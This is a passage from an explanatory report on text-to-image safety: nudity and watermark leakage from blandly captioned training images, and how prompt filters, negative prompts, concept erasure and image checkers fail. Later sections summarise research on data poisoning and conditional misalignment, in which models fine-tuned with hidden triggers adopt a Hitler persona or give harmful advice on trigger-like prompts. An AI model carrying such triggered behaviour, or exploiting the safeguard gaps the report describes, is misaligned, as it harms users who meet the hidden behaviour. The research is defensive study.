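|---|---|---|---|
| Original web text | 68% | 41% | 62% |
| Long synthetic captions | 68% | 68% | 70% |

*Before this training, the generator drew men in 52% of pictures.*

Caption wording made a difference of 8 percentage points, but the output of the generator trained on web text was still much closer to the images than to the captions. The captions mentioned men far less often than the images showed them, yet the generator still drew men. A generator trained on explicit images with bland captions might likewise draw nudity by default.

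Brack and colleagues emphasize the strong influence of captions in the main text, but in the supplement they suspect that the images matter more. The table supports both views, since captions shifted the result but the images set its approximate level. Neither captions nor images reliably predict the output for rare subjects. Men made up less than 30% of the psychologists in the images and captions, but about 80% of those the generators drew. Brack and colleagues attribute this to the small number of psychologists in the training set. Nudes are also scarce in most filtered sets, so how often they appear on innocent prompts could be just as erratic.

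The synthetic captions described gender accurately, but prompts that left gender out still produced images of men. This doesn't contradict the claim that accurate captions would reduce leakage to zero, because leaving out gender can't imply that a person has none when nearly everyone in a photograph looks like a man or a woman. But if a captioner always names nudity, a caption that doesn't mention it implies that the person is clothed.

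Another result suggests that generators do learn to treat omissions this way. When Brack and colleagues trained a generator on long captions that described every aspect of each image and then gave it a very short prompt, it used the most generic option for anything the prompt left out. Its pictures often had plain grey backgrounds and looked much alike. The researchers regard this as a fault, but the same tendency would keep nudity out of ordinary pictures if the training captions had named it wherever it appeared.

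### Watermarks nobody asked for

Stock-photo companies put visible watermarks on preview images. Captions presumably seldom mention them, though nobody seems to have counted, so watermarks are a useful example of a concept that appears in commercial training data without being named. In *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited*, decided by the High Court of Justice on 4 November 2025, the photo agency Getty Images complained that Stable Diffusion reproduced its watermarks. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the developer, Stability AI, accepted that the model could do so but disputed the prompts Getty had used to demonstrate it.

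Mrs Justice Joanna Smith found that some pictures from early versions of Stable Diffusion infringed Getty's trade marks. *Getty Images v Stability AI*, a summary by the law firm CMS, describes the infringement as specific and quite limited. The judge later allowed Getty to appeal, but on a separate copyright claim, according to Mondaq's *Getty Images v Stability AI focus on trade mark infringement*.

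Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm, quotes the judge's explanation that Stability had used different datasets and filters to train different versions, so one version might produce the marks and another might not. Getty never showed that later versions produced any.

The judgment shows that an unrequested watermark can pass from training images into generated pictures, and that whether it does depends on the datasets and filters used. It doesn't establish how often this happened on ordinary prompts. Taylor Wessing notes that some of the watermarked pictures users made couldn't be tied to any version of the model. It adds that at least one came from a pre-release version, which underwent substantial "de-watermarking" before release.

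Researchers have also found that deliberately pairing unsafe images with harmless captions can make a generator produce unsafe pictures for related harmless prompts.

These findings conflict with the conclusion of Friedrich and colleagues that contamination is invisible to ordinary users, if that conclusion is meant to cover all generators and captions, but they are compatible with the experiment behind it, whose captions may well have named the unsafe content. Watermarks may also appear on innocent prompts more readily than nudity does. A company's watermark looks almost the same in every image and can appear over any subject, so a generator trains on nearly the same pattern many times. Nude bodies vary far more and probably cluster in a few settings, so a test with prompts about dogs and mountains might find watermarks but miss the nudity.

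## Which safeguards fail when the content has no name

A user types "a man lies on an unmade bed", and the generator draws a nude man because some of the nudes in its training set had that same caption. Whether a safeguard stops the picture depends on what it acts on. Word-based safeguards act on the prompt or on the generator's link between a word and what it draws. Image-based safeguards check the picture itself, either while it is being generated or after it is finished.

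### Filters that read the prompt

A prompt filter checks a request against a list of forbidden words or passes it to a text classifier. A request for a man on a bed gets through, as it should. A service that noticed this request can produce explicit or violent images could block the phrase, but it would then also refuse people who use it to ask for a picture of a man resting.

The wording of a prompt is a poor guide to whether the picture will be unsafe, even in a generator trained on web captions. *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports expert labels for nudity, violence and horror on 8,015 pictures by Stable Diffusion 1.4, along with toxic-language scores for the prompts. Harmless or mildly negative prompts produced unsafe pictures about half the time. Clearly offensive prompts did so about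 a quarter of the time, partly because many of them expressed opinions and described nothing to draw. All the prompts came from collections chosen for unsafe content, so these rates don't apply to ordinary use.

One of those collections, I2P, has 4,703 prompts that people wrote for image generators. In *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a text classifier on it, with the threshold set to flag 5% of harmless prompts. The classifier caught 11% of the nudity prompts and 21% of the violence prompts.

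### Steering away from a word

A negative prompt describes what the user doesn't want, and the program puts it in place of the empty caption in the guidance formula. With n for the negative prompt:

guided prediction = ε(z, n) + w × [ε(z, c) − ε(z, n)]

The picture then moves away from whatever the generator draws for n. By the same algebra as before, this roughly amounts to sampling from

p(image | c) × [p(c | image) ÷ p(n | image)]^(w − 1)

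Suppose n is "nude", and let k be how many times likelier that word is for a nude picture than for a clothed one, according to what the generator has learned. If the main prompt fits both kinds of picture equally well, the negative prompt divides the odds of a nude by k^(w − 1). For a prompt that leaks 5% of the time, with w = 3, the result is:

| Link between "nude" and nudity | k | Nudes drawn |
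|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 5% |
| Very weak | 1.5 | 2.3% |
| Weak | 3 | 0.6% |
| Moderate | 10 | 0.05% |

With no link, the negative prompt has no effect on the nude man. But in theory even a weak link can have a large effect, so the erratic control that a text encoder may give over a word missing from the captions could still be useful. The formula assumes perfect predictions, so real generators will do worse.

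Safe Latent Diffusion, published in 2023, automated this kind of steering. At each step it makes an extra prediction for a fixed description of unsafe content and pushes the picture away from it. *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) points out that many such methods use one description to specify what to avoid, signal that it is present, set the correction, and determine how long the correction lasts. If training never linked the description to nudity, all four functions should fail together. The paper also argues that these methods become less reliable when harmful and harmless content are entangled in the half-finished picture. Such entanglement is likely for a nude image whose caption was also used for thousands of images of clothed men.

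Some newer methods add a step that doesn't depend on the prompt's wording. *DTVI* (2026) gives the example of "a woman, renaissance style, art", which may imply a nude without mentioning one. Its method first removes unsafe meaning from the text, then weakens the part of the generator's internal image features that points in an unsafe direction. Such a direction might exist for content without a name, but the experiment with hats that no caption mentioned suggests that it may be hard to separate from everything else.

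### Watermarks that no word could remove

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit Concept Removal of Diffusion Models*, studied content that appears although the prompt doesn't mention it. They found that Stable Diffusion 1.5 put watermarks in about 11% of the pictures it made from a set of ordinary web captions. Asking for a watermark made no detectable difference. Over 1,000 pictures, the correlation between the word "watermark" in the prompt and a watermark in the picture was −0.08. When they mapped which parts of a picture the word influenced, the map didn't highlight the watermark.

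The researchers suspected that the generator drew watermarks because the training captions left them out. To test this, they fine-tuned it on a set of photographs, half of them watermarked, with captions that never mentioned the watermarks. Watermarks became more common in its pictures as training went on. In further runs, the generator drew watermarks more often when the training set contained more watermarked photographs.

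They then applied several safeguards to the original generator. One was Erased Stable Diffusion, which edits the generator's weights to remove a named concept. They measured unsafe content separately, on I2P prompts:

| Safeguard | Pictures with watermarks | Unsafe pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.1% | 39% |
| Erased Stable Diffusion | 11.3% | 19% |
| Negative prompt | 11.1% | 16% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 9.9% | 13% |
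| Liu and colleagues' remedy | 7.3% | 9% |

The three existing methods cut unsafe content by half or more but barely reduced watermarks. Stable Diffusion 1.5 learned from web text, which often names nudity and violence, so safeguards can use those words to suppress that content. The two results aren't directly comparable, because a watermark is a small overlay and the tests used different prompts and detectors. Still, they suggest that word-based safeguards may do much worse on a generator trained on bland captions than in most published tests, which used early versions of Stable Diffusion.

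The team also built three training sets with unmentioned content: 833 cartoons with QR codes pasted onto a quarter of the training images, 160,000 photographs of which half had watermarks, and a million images that all contained text. After fine-tuning on each set, the generator drew the unmentioned content at these rates:

| Unmentioned content | Share of training images | No safeguard | Negative prompt | Safe Latent Diffusion | Erased Stable Diffusion | Remedy |
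|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QR codes | 25% | 75% | 60% | 70% | 18% | 5% |
| Watermarks | 50% | 30% | 28% | 33% | 29% | 5% |
| Text | 100% | 72% | 66% | 66% | 38% | 13% |

QR codes appeared three times as often in the generated images as in the training images, and watermarks appeared less often, so the training share is again only a rough guide to the default rate. Erased Stable Diffusion did reduce QR codes and text. Liu and colleagues explain that it trains the generator away from its own earlier pictures, whatever they contain. When most of those pictures contain a QR code, the method removes the codes even if the generator has not linked the word to them. But it also removes other content, and the quality of the cartoons fell sharply.

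Their remedy uses a detector to find the content in the training images, then adds the missing name to the captions, along with special tokens for the content's position. After fine-tuning, the name and positions serve as a negative prompt. The new captions produced most of the benefit. Adding just the name cut watermarks from 30.4% to 17.0%, and adding the positions cut them to 7.4%. A generator fine-tuned only on images without watermarks scored 7.1%. The negative prompt then brought the best version from 7.2% to about 5%.

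The method was less effective on watermarks in the original generator, where the team trained only the new words and not the model's weights. No detector could locate violence in the images, so the team applied the method to violence without position data. On the I2P prompts for violence, it reduced the share of violent pictures from 40% to 13%, compared with 19% for an ordinary negative prompt.

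### Erasing a concept by its name

Erased Stable Diffusion compares what a frozen copy of the generator predicts for "nudity" with what it predicts for no prompt, then trains the generator to shift its prediction in the opposite direction when it receives that word. If the captions never linked the word to nudity, the two predictions barely differ in ways related to nudity, so reversing the difference does little to suppress it. Even if the generator has learned the link, the training centres on that word and may not prevent cases like our nude man, who appeared in response to a prompt about a bed.

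Chen and colleagues tested how far the effect of one keyword spreads to related ones. They describe the keywords as erasure targets, but for this test they used negative prompts and left the weights alone. Each percentage is the fall in the number of flagged pictures compared with the unmodified generator, so 100% means that none remained. Naming "nudity" removed every flagged picture for prompts about nudity, 80% for prompts about sex and 60% for prompts about genitalia. Naming "genitalia" removed only 15% for prompts about nudity. The violence results were just as lopsided:

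| Prompts about | Fall after naming "violence" | Fall after naming "blood" |
|---|---|---|
| Violence | 100% | 33% |
| Fight | 74% | 0% |
| Corpse | 89% | 74% |
| Weapons | 70% | 10% |
| Blood | 39% | 56% |

In a third group, naming "horror" cut flagged pictures by 44% for prompts about exposed bone and by 5% for prompts about human flesh. Each percentage seems to be based on 20 pictures or fewer, so small differences mean little. But naming even the broadest words clearly doesn't suppress all related content. All of these words also openly describe sex or violence, while a phrase like "an unmade bed" is much further from "nudity" than "genitalia" is.

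Other methods retrain the text encoder. Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TEA*, pair a prompt such as "a topless woman in garden" with one about a woman there in a summer dress, and train the encoder until a second network can't tell the two kinds apart. They prove a limit on what remains:

R(concept prompts) ≤ R(concept-free prompts) + ½ × d

R is the chance that a picture shows the concept, and d measures how well the best classifier could separate the encoder's output for the two kinds of prompt. Training shrinks d. Farashah and colleagues assume R is close to zero for concept-free prompts, because they define these as prompts that don't produce the concept. With leakage, that assumption fails. If "a man lies on an unmade bed" yields a nude 5% of the time, perfect training would make "a nude man lies on an unmade bed" yield one 5% of the time too. The Safe-CLIP runs by Friedrich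 and colleagues are consistent with this, since a toned-down encoder reduced unsafe output but didn't eliminate it.

Some erasure methods also learn from example pictures. Chen and colleagues made theirs by prompting the generator with keywords, so their version still needed words that would produce the content. A developer could instead use training photographs that a classifier had flagged. Erasure can have severe side effects. MACE cut unsafe pictures by 85% on prompts designed to defeat safeguards, but it had the worst picture quality of the 13 methods tested and followed prompts least well. Another method, SalUn, suppressed feet, armpits and bellies more than genitals, apparently because it had learned to treat the whole body as nudity.

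### Checking the picture

A classifier that examines finished pictures learns what nudity looks like from its own labelled images, so it can block pictures in which it recognizes nudity, however the generator's training captions were worded. Stable Diffusion 1.4 came with such a checker, which turns flagged pictures black.

Several recent methods inspect the picture before it is finished, mainly to save computation. Ordinary classifiers do badly at that stage because the picture is still noisy. *FlowGuard* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) converts the generator's half-finished state into a blurry image of 128 by 128 pixels, filters out some of the noise, and passes the image to a classifier trained first on clean pictures and then on noisier ones. At step 20 of 50, it caught between 65% and 94% of unsafe pictures, depending on which of nine generators made them. An ordinary classifier tested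 at the same step flagged every picture, including the safe ones.

*Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates what the finished picture will look like and takes a weighted average of its scores from NudeNet and OpenAI's moderation tool. *InGuard* (2026), from Alibaba, combines a prompt check with a check of the half-finished picture. When it stops a picture, it skips at least half of the generation steps. The paper also measures how often five current generators produced risky pictures from harmless prompts, including prompts written to come close to a forbidden subject. The rate was at most 3.2% in any group, including any false alarms. Leakage in these generators therefore seems uncommon on average, though a few phrases could still leak often.

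A picture check can also trigger a repair. In *Test-Time Scaling for Safe Text-Guided Image Generation via Intermediate Clean Estimates*, Sakurai, Yan and Xu (2026) use CLIP to compare the emerging picture with a list of forbidden concepts. CLIP already associates the names of these concepts with the content, so the generator doesn't have to. When there is a match, the program adjusts the numbers computed from the prompt and restarts the picture from the same noise. But the adjustment still works through the text input, so if that input has little control over nudity, the program might have to change the man or the bed to remove the nudity.

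The method that Li and colleagues propose measures the prompt's effect during generation rather than checking the picture itself. At steps 5, 10 and 15, it subtracts the generator's internal activity without the prompt from its activity with the prompt. Both runs start from the same half-finished picture, so a nude that is already forming would affect both and largely cancel out. The difference would mostly reflect a man and a bed. The method may therefore miss this leak, but it could catch one caused by a euphemism that the generator has learned to associate with nudity. Li and colleagues designed and tested it to catch unsafe requests, which it did very well, but not to catch unsafe pictures that come from innocent requests.

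### Gore and injury

Bland captions don't weaken classifiers that check the images themselves for gore, but many available classifiers weren't built to detect it. NudeNet detects only exposed body parts. *InGuard* describes Stable Diffusion's built-in checker as a filter for sexual content, and warns that common image classifiers target different kinds of content, so their coverage of gore needs separate testing.

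Chen and colleagues tested classifiers against their experts' labels. A classifier based on CLIP found only 35% of the violent images. Another, trained on unsafe images, found 16% of the images labelled horror, a category that covers exposed bone and human flesh. A model that answers questions about images found 95% of the horror images. Users describe in text what it should look for, so a service could ask it about open wounds or missing limbs, although nobody seems to have measured how well it would answer.

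Checks during generation also miss more violence than nudity. On I2P prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.4, Li and colleagues' detector caught 99% of the nudity requests but 83% of the violent ones. An older detector that reads the predicted noise caught 97% and 77%. Yang and colleagues include violent and disturbing pictures in their training labels but report one score for all unsafe content. A blurry 128-by-128-pixel image probably shows a nude body more clearly than a cut on a hand.

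### Hosted services and downloaded weights

Defenders of sanitized captions can reasonably answer much of this. If the model hasn't learned to link the word "nudity" to nude images, users can't exclude nudity by name, but they can't request it that way either, at least in the simplest case. Defenders can add that a company running the generator on its own computers doesn't need that link to catch explicit images that appear unrequested, because it can check every picture before anyone sees it.

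The arrangement is coherent, but it depends heavily on the check. FlowGuard's results for Stable Diffusion 3 imply that it caught 88% of unsafe pictures and wrongly flagged 8% of safe ones. On the service imagined earlier, with 10,000 leaks among ten million pictures a day, the check would stop about 8,800 leaks, miss about 1,200, and block roughly 800,000 harmless pictures. When leaks are this rare, even a small error rate means that most of the blocked pictures are harmless. The number of false alarms should be lower in practice, since the safe test pictures came from prompts in a toxic category. The service could also use the early check only to select pictures for a better classifier to examine once they are finished.

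Anyone who downloads the weights can remove outside checks, so Chen and colleagues consider safeguards that leave the weights unchanged potentially unsuitable for open models. Only the effects of training remain in the downloaded weights. The usual way to remove content after training is to erase it by name, which is least reliable for content that the captions never named. A person who wants to avoid explicit images can still run a checker on a home computer, but needs to know that even an innocent prompt might make one necessary.

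## Deleting the image, naming its content or keeping the bland caption

A developer who finds explicit images with bland captions before training can prevent many of these failures. The developer can delete the images, caption them accurately, or keep the captions and rely on other safeguards. If the images are illegal, however, the developer has to remove and report them regardless of their captions.

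### Illegal images

US-based companies must report suspected child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), according to The Star's *Amazon found 'high volume' of child sex abuse material* (2026). Several AI developers have also committed to finding, removing and reporting it in training data under the *Generative AI Principles* of Thorn, a child-protection charity. In 2025 NCMEC received more than 12,000 reports of such material in training data, in addition to 1.1 million reports from Amazon's AI services (NCMEC's *The work never stops*). Amazon removed the material before training its models (Bloomberg's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data*, 2026).

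Captions made no difference to that search. A post by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society explains that Amazon compared digital fingerprints of its files with those of known abuse images. This method can't find new abuse images, and Thorn's *Safety by Design one year of progress* warns that ordinary adult-content filters may miss them too. A developer whose filter flags a batch of nudes therefore needs specialist tools and expert review before choosing a caption policy.

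Lawful adult sexual images also pose a risk, because a generator may combine what it learns from them with what it learns from harmless pictures of children. Stability AI's *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* includes a commitment to keep the two kinds of image apart in training. Accurate captions don't remove this risk, which is a reason to delete adult sexual images from the training data of a general-purpose generator that also learns to draw children.

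### What deletion cost OpenAI

Before releasing DALL-E 2 in 2022, OpenAI filtered sexual and graphically violent pictures out of a collection of hundreds of millions of images. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* explains that OpenAI feared the model might otherwise produce explicit images even for seemingly innocuous prompts.

OpenAI trained a classifier for each category on a few hundred examples and counterexamples. People then checked images it had flagged, which mostly corrected false alarms. To find what it missed, the team trained hundreds of versions on different parts of the labelled data, noted which explicit or violent images they tended to overlook, and searched the whole collection for similar ones. The team set the final threshold to catch all explicit or violent images, even at the expense of harmless ones. OpenAI reasoned that it could always teach a generator something new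 with further training, but that making it forget something would be much harder.

To test the filters, OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. When prompted for explicit or graphic content, the filtered copy produced less of it. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered copy drew more men than women, and the filtered copy drew almost only men. Filtering had reduced the frequency of "woman" in the captions by 14% but of "man" by only 6%. OpenAI suspected that this was because the web images showed women in more sexualized contexts, and that the classifiers might also be biased.

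The remedy was to give some of the remaining images more weight in training. The team trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered collection, and multiplied each image's training error by

P(unfiltered | image) ÷ P(filtered | image)

If the classifier gives an image an 80% chance of being from the unfiltered collection, the image gets a weight of 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. Images of the kinds the filters removed most often therefore count for more. With these weights, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" came within about 1% of their original values.

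The word count can reveal a bias only if captions mention what the filter removed. Captions nearly always mention a woman when the picture shows one. But if a safety-tuned captioner avoids "breastfeeding" or "mastectomy scar", the count can't reveal that a filter has deleted most pictures of breastfeeding or mastectomy scars.

The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the deleted images hadn't broken OpenAI's rules. A developer can replace the lost volume. In a language-model experiment, *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023) replaced the text removed by a toxicity filter with non-toxic text. But replacement images of other subjects don't restore the missing images of women. Filters designed for other purposes can also be uneven. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) audited a filter that keeps images whose captions match them closely, and found that it more often excluded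 data relating to LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger men.

Deletion may also weaken the remaining controls. *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) reports this problem in "unlearned" generators, whose developers have tried to erase a concept after training. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) cites a similar pattern in language models, which became worse at recognizing toxic text when their training data contained less of it. The results of Friedrich and colleagues suggest that a generator trained on few nudes may still piece one together from harmless images. A negative prompt might then do little to stop it.

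### Nudity and anatomy

No published experiment appears to have removed only the nudity from a training set and then measured how accurately the generator draws anatomy. Users often blame distorted bodies on the removal of nude images, which is plausible because artists study nude models partly to draw clothed people better.

Two versions of Stable Diffusion offer a rough comparison, because the developer retrained version 2.1 on filtered data to reduce explicit content (*Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection* (2025)). *Selective Amnesia* (2023) gives the number of exposed body parts that NudeNet detected when each version drew the 4,703 prompts in I2P:

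| Exposed body part | Version 1.4 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Female breasts | 295 | 154 |
| Belly | 171 | 124 |
| Armpits | 214 | 191 |
| Feet | 39 | 30 |
| Female genitalia | 23 | 14 |
| Male genitalia | 6 | 6 |

The count for breasts fell by almost half, while the counts for armpits and feet, which are common in harmless photographs, fell much less. These counts measure how often each version drew a body part, not how well. The versions also use different text encoders, so the filter may not explain the whole difference.

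*When Image Generation Goes Wrong* (2024) manually reviewed images from Stable Diffusion models and found that they drew female nudity more precisely than male nudity and often gave men female or mixed genitals. The cause could be a shortage of male nudes in the training data or captions that didn't describe what the pictures showed. These errors are in naked bodies, though, while the argument for keeping nude images is mostly about clothed ones.

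Friedrich and colleagues found no measurable quality loss, which is the best controlled evidence against that argument. But they scored pictures made from captions of everyday photographs, and slightly worse shoulders would hardly change those scores. Their training images also came from other generators, which had learned to draw bodies from their own data. The model could have picked up much of that knowledge from the clothed figures left after deletion. A developer training on real photographs couldn't count on this.

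### Labelling bad data in language models

Accurate captions keep the images in the training data and give users a word for excluding the content as well as requesting it. No experiment has compared accurate captioning with deletion for explicit images, but researchers have compared labelling bad data with removing it in language models.

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, trained small models from scratch on text that included toxic language. In a method called conditional training, they scored each sentence with a classifier and put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. They then generated text starting from the "good" marker. The average toxicity score of that text was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary training.

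They also tried deleting the worst documents and repeating the rest to keep the amount of training the same. This filtering was the best or second-best method on all three of their tests, which covered toxicity, private information and code style. On the last two, however, it reduced the models' general ability more than any other method did.

Labelling worked better the earlier it began. On the private-information test, where lower is better, models scored 0.0013 with labels throughout training, 0.0018 with labels only for the last half, and 0.0023 with labels only for the last tenth. This fits the video experiments of Zheng and colleagues, in which later training on correct captions repaired little of the heavier damage from bad ones.

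A label can name an image's source instead of describing its content. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes language models trained with each document's web source in front of the text. When prompted with the address of English Wikipedia, these models wrote less toxic text than an ordinary model given the same address. An image generator's developer could similarly add the source website to a caption when the captioner omits nudity.

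Conditional training is fairly similar to accurate captioning, since in both cases the model learns the content and its label together from the start. But Korbak and colleagues marked every sentence as good or bad, whereas the absence of the word "nude" from a caption indicates a clean image only if the captioner names nudity reliably.

### Inoculation prompting and its failures

A later method applies labels when developers fine-tune a finished language model. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a model on answers to maths questions, half in Spanish and half in French. Without labels, the model answered other prompts in Spanish about 60% of the time. When the researchers added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to the Spanish half only, and left it out at test time, the model reliably answered in French. In the same way, captions that name nudity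 should make clothed people the default for an image model.

The wording has to relate to the unwanted behaviour. In another test, a meaningless string and an instruction that didn't mention the behaviour both failed. Wichers and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, found that instructions that strongly produce a behaviour before training are best at suppressing it afterwards.

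Inoculation becomes unreliable if no instruction can produce the behaviour before training. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) tried it on a letter cipher that the model couldn't yet write and on hate speech that a safety-tuned model refused to produce, and it failed in both cases. An untrained generator can't draw nudes whatever the prompt, so inoculation is a poor parallel for training from scratch and a closer one for fine-tuning a finished generator on explicit images. The hate-speech result also suggests that an accurate caption may not work as a label if the generator's encoder tones the caption down, as Safe-CLIP does.

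Suppressed behaviour can also return on prompts that don't ask for it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) used training data in which some answers matched Hitler's biography. Models fine-tuned on this data without a label identified themselves as Hitler 31% of the time. Most models trained with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" almost never did so when the instruction was absent, but nearly always did when it was present. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also produced the persona at substantial rates, although results varied widely between training runs. Typing "no nudity" into an image generator's main prompt might similarly produce nudity. A negative prompt avoids this problem because the program steers the image away from whatever the negative prompt lists.

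More selective labelling helps. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) compared ordinary and selective inoculation on prompts that didn't request the unwanted behaviour, and the behaviour leaked less with selective inoculation in all 36 comparisons. In the paper's harmful-advice tests, it leaked most on prompts with the same structure as the training instruction.

The label can also be a made-up word. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) invented a token and trained a model on documents explaining that AIs may misbehave where it appears. They then fine-tuned the model on harmful advice with the token present. When the token was absent, the model gave harmful advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model without that preparation. The method did no better than ordinary inoculation, didn't work reliably on a smaller and a larger model,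 and failed more often on prompts resembling the training instructions.

These experiments support labelling as a way to make unwanted content rarer by default, but not as a way to block it. Users can also discover a trigger more easily in an image generator than in a text model. A text model may show a strange persona only in response to an unusual instruction, whereas people constantly ask image generators for beds, baths and beaches.

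### Labels in image generators

Park, Koh and colleagues (2024) provide the closest example in an image generator with *Illustrious*, an anime model trained mainly on lists of tags. They report that randomly dropping tags during training, as is usual, led to occasional provocative pictures. They therefore never dropped provocative tags, and found that users could then avoid such content by leaving those tags out of the prompt or steering away from them. The paper gives no before-and-after rates, so it supports accurate labelling but doesn't show how much the labelling helps.

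Labelling has also worked better than deletion on harmless images. In *Don't drop your samples! Coherence-aware training benefits Conditional diffusion*, Dufour, Besnier and colleagues (2024) used a separate model to score how well each caption matched its image. One generator received this score as a label alongside the caption, while another trained without the worst-matching images, about three-eighths of the set. On a standard measure of picture quality, where lower is better, the results were 69.4 with labels, 85.8 with deletion and 91.9 with neither.

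Labelling would probably have a much smaller benefit for explicit images, because deleting 1% of a dataset wastes far less data than deleting three-eighths. Deletion also gave slightly better agreement between prompts and pictures than labelling did in generators of the same size. A score for that agreement might not detect sanitized captions, and neither might other quality checks.

*SDXL* (2023) describes a simpler case, in which the model receives each training image's original size as an extra input. Earlier versions of Stable Diffusion discarded small images, but SDXL kept them, and users can ask for the look of a large image. An input for "explicit" or "not explicit" could work the same way, and a classifier could fill it in without the captioner's help.

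### When a bland caption could be the best choice

Keeping the bland caption makes most sense when the image is worth keeping, nobody needs to request its explicit content, and the content is unlikely to appear by accident. A photograph of a museum hall with a small nude statue in the background probably meets all three conditions. Thousands of similar captions belong to photographs of halls without nudes, and the statue would do little harm if it did appear.

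Keeping the bland caption is harder to justify for an image that is mainly about a naked body. It is better than deletion only if the image teaches the generator something it wouldn't learn from other pictures. Better anatomy is the usual suggestion, but nobody has measured the effect. The bland caption is better than an accurate one only if omitting the word prevents more harm from deliberate requests than it causes through leakage. In the experiment with unmentioned hats, omitting the word blocked requests but not leakage.

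The bland caption must also be true and shared with many harmless images, which rules out the beige bodysuit and any euphemism the captioner uses mainly for nudes. In small training sets, even a few images with unwanted content can be too many. *Coffee* (2025) reports that Stable Diffusion 2.1 began to add rifles, sunglasses and smoking after fine-tuning on ten images that included such content.

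A developer who chooses bland captions needs to test prompts that resemble them. In one experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, a fifth of the training recipes were poisonous, and all the poisonous ones were for fish. The model seemed harmless on general questions, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were harmful. None were harmful when the user said the same about a road trip. Tests with general prompts could similarly fail to reveal that an image generator produces explicit or violent images.

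### The policies compared

In this table, "measured" means an experiment tested the effect, and "inferred" means the effect follows from the policy itself, the account of training or a related experiment.

| | Delete the image | Write an accurate caption | Keep the bland caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | Succeed less often but don't stop (measured) | Succeed most easily (inferred) | Succeed less often and erratically (measured for hats, inferred for nudity) |
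| Leakage | Comes from missed images and new combinations of harmless ones (inferred) | Near zero if captions always name the content (inferred) | Follows the share of explicit images with similar captions (inferred); actual rate for nudity unknown |
| Exclusion by name | Probably weak, but unknown | Works (measured for watermarks, inferred for nudity) | Fails (measured for watermarks, inferred for nudity) |
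| Data lost | From 1.2% to about 5% (measured) | None (inferred) | None (inferred) |

An example with invented rates shows how much depends on the tools. Suppose a developer has 8 million images, of which 96,000 are explicit and have bland captions. A classifier catches 90% of the explicit images and wrongly flags 1% of the others. A frank captioner names the content in 95% of the explicit images it receives.

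The last column uses the earlier example of 20,000 images captioned "a man lies on an unmade bed", 1,000 of which show a nude man. It gives the share of nudes among the images that still have that caption, which is the leakage to expect from a perfect generator without guidance.

| Policy | Images deleted | Explicit images still bland | Nudes on the bed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every caption | 0 | 96,000 | 5% |
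| Delete flagged images | 165,440 | 9,600 | 0.5% |
| Recaption flagged images | 0 | 13,920 | 0.8% |
| Recaption all images | 0 | 4,800 | 0.3% |

Of the 165,440 images deleted, 79,040 are harmless. With filters as broad as DALL-E 2's, which removed 5% of the data, the developer would delete 400,000 images, at least 304,000 of them harmless.

Recaptioning only the flagged images is slightly worse than deleting them, because the classifier misses the same 9,600 explicit images and the captioner then fails on some of the flagged ones. Recaptioning every image works better because it doesn't depend on the classifier. But if the captioner named the content only 80% of the time, 19,200 explicit images would keep bland captions, twice as many as after deletion. The developer could also delete every image that either tool identifies as explicit. If the tools' mistakes were unrelated, only 480 explicit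 images would remain, but each tool is more likely to miss an image that the other misses.

### Services, open releases and specialist uses

A company that runs the generator on its own computers can benefit most from accurate captions. It can refuse prompts that request nudity, add "nude" to the negative prompt of every other request, and check the finished pictures. It could also label explicit images with a made-up tag and strip that tag from users' prompts. O'Brien and colleagues see a similar advantage in their invented token, since developers can stop the model from producing it. Deletion is simpler for a service that never intends to offer nudity, provided the company checks which other people the deletion removes from the data. With bland captions, the service has to rely on checking the finished pictures to stop unrequested nudity.

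The developer of an open-weight model can't enforce any of those measures. Accurate captions teach the model a word for nudity. Any user can then put that word in a prompt, including people who want to make abusive pictures, but users can also use it to exclude nudity. Developers who accept adult uses may prefer accurate captions, as the makers of hobbyist generators often do. For developers who don't accept those uses, deletion is the better choice because its effects stay in the weights, although later fine-tuning can weaken them. Bland captions are hard to justify for an open-weight model, because determined users can teach it the missing word while ordinary users have to do without it.

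Deletion is a poor choice for medical and news images. A generator used to train paramedics has to draw wounds, and a broad safety filter would remove the pictures it needs most. The classifier that Friedrich and colleagues used also flags weapons and disasters, so filtering a news collection with it could remove photographs of soldiers and floods. Removing several kinds of content also makes it harder to treat them differently later. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* makes this point about language models, which learn to distinguish familiar material from unfamiliar, but not one missing subject from another. By analogy, a developer who deletes both nudity and injuries may struggle to build a generator that will draw a burn but not a nude.

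Such a generator needs captions that are specific as well as frank. Training on the caption "A deep burn on the left forearm" lets users request that injury and helps keep it out of pictures of healthy arms. If the captioner instead writes "a patient's arm resting on a sheet", the generator may produce a burn when asked for a healthy patient, or the wrong injury when asked for a burn. The developer can keep the captions accurate and limit misuse by restricting access to the generator.
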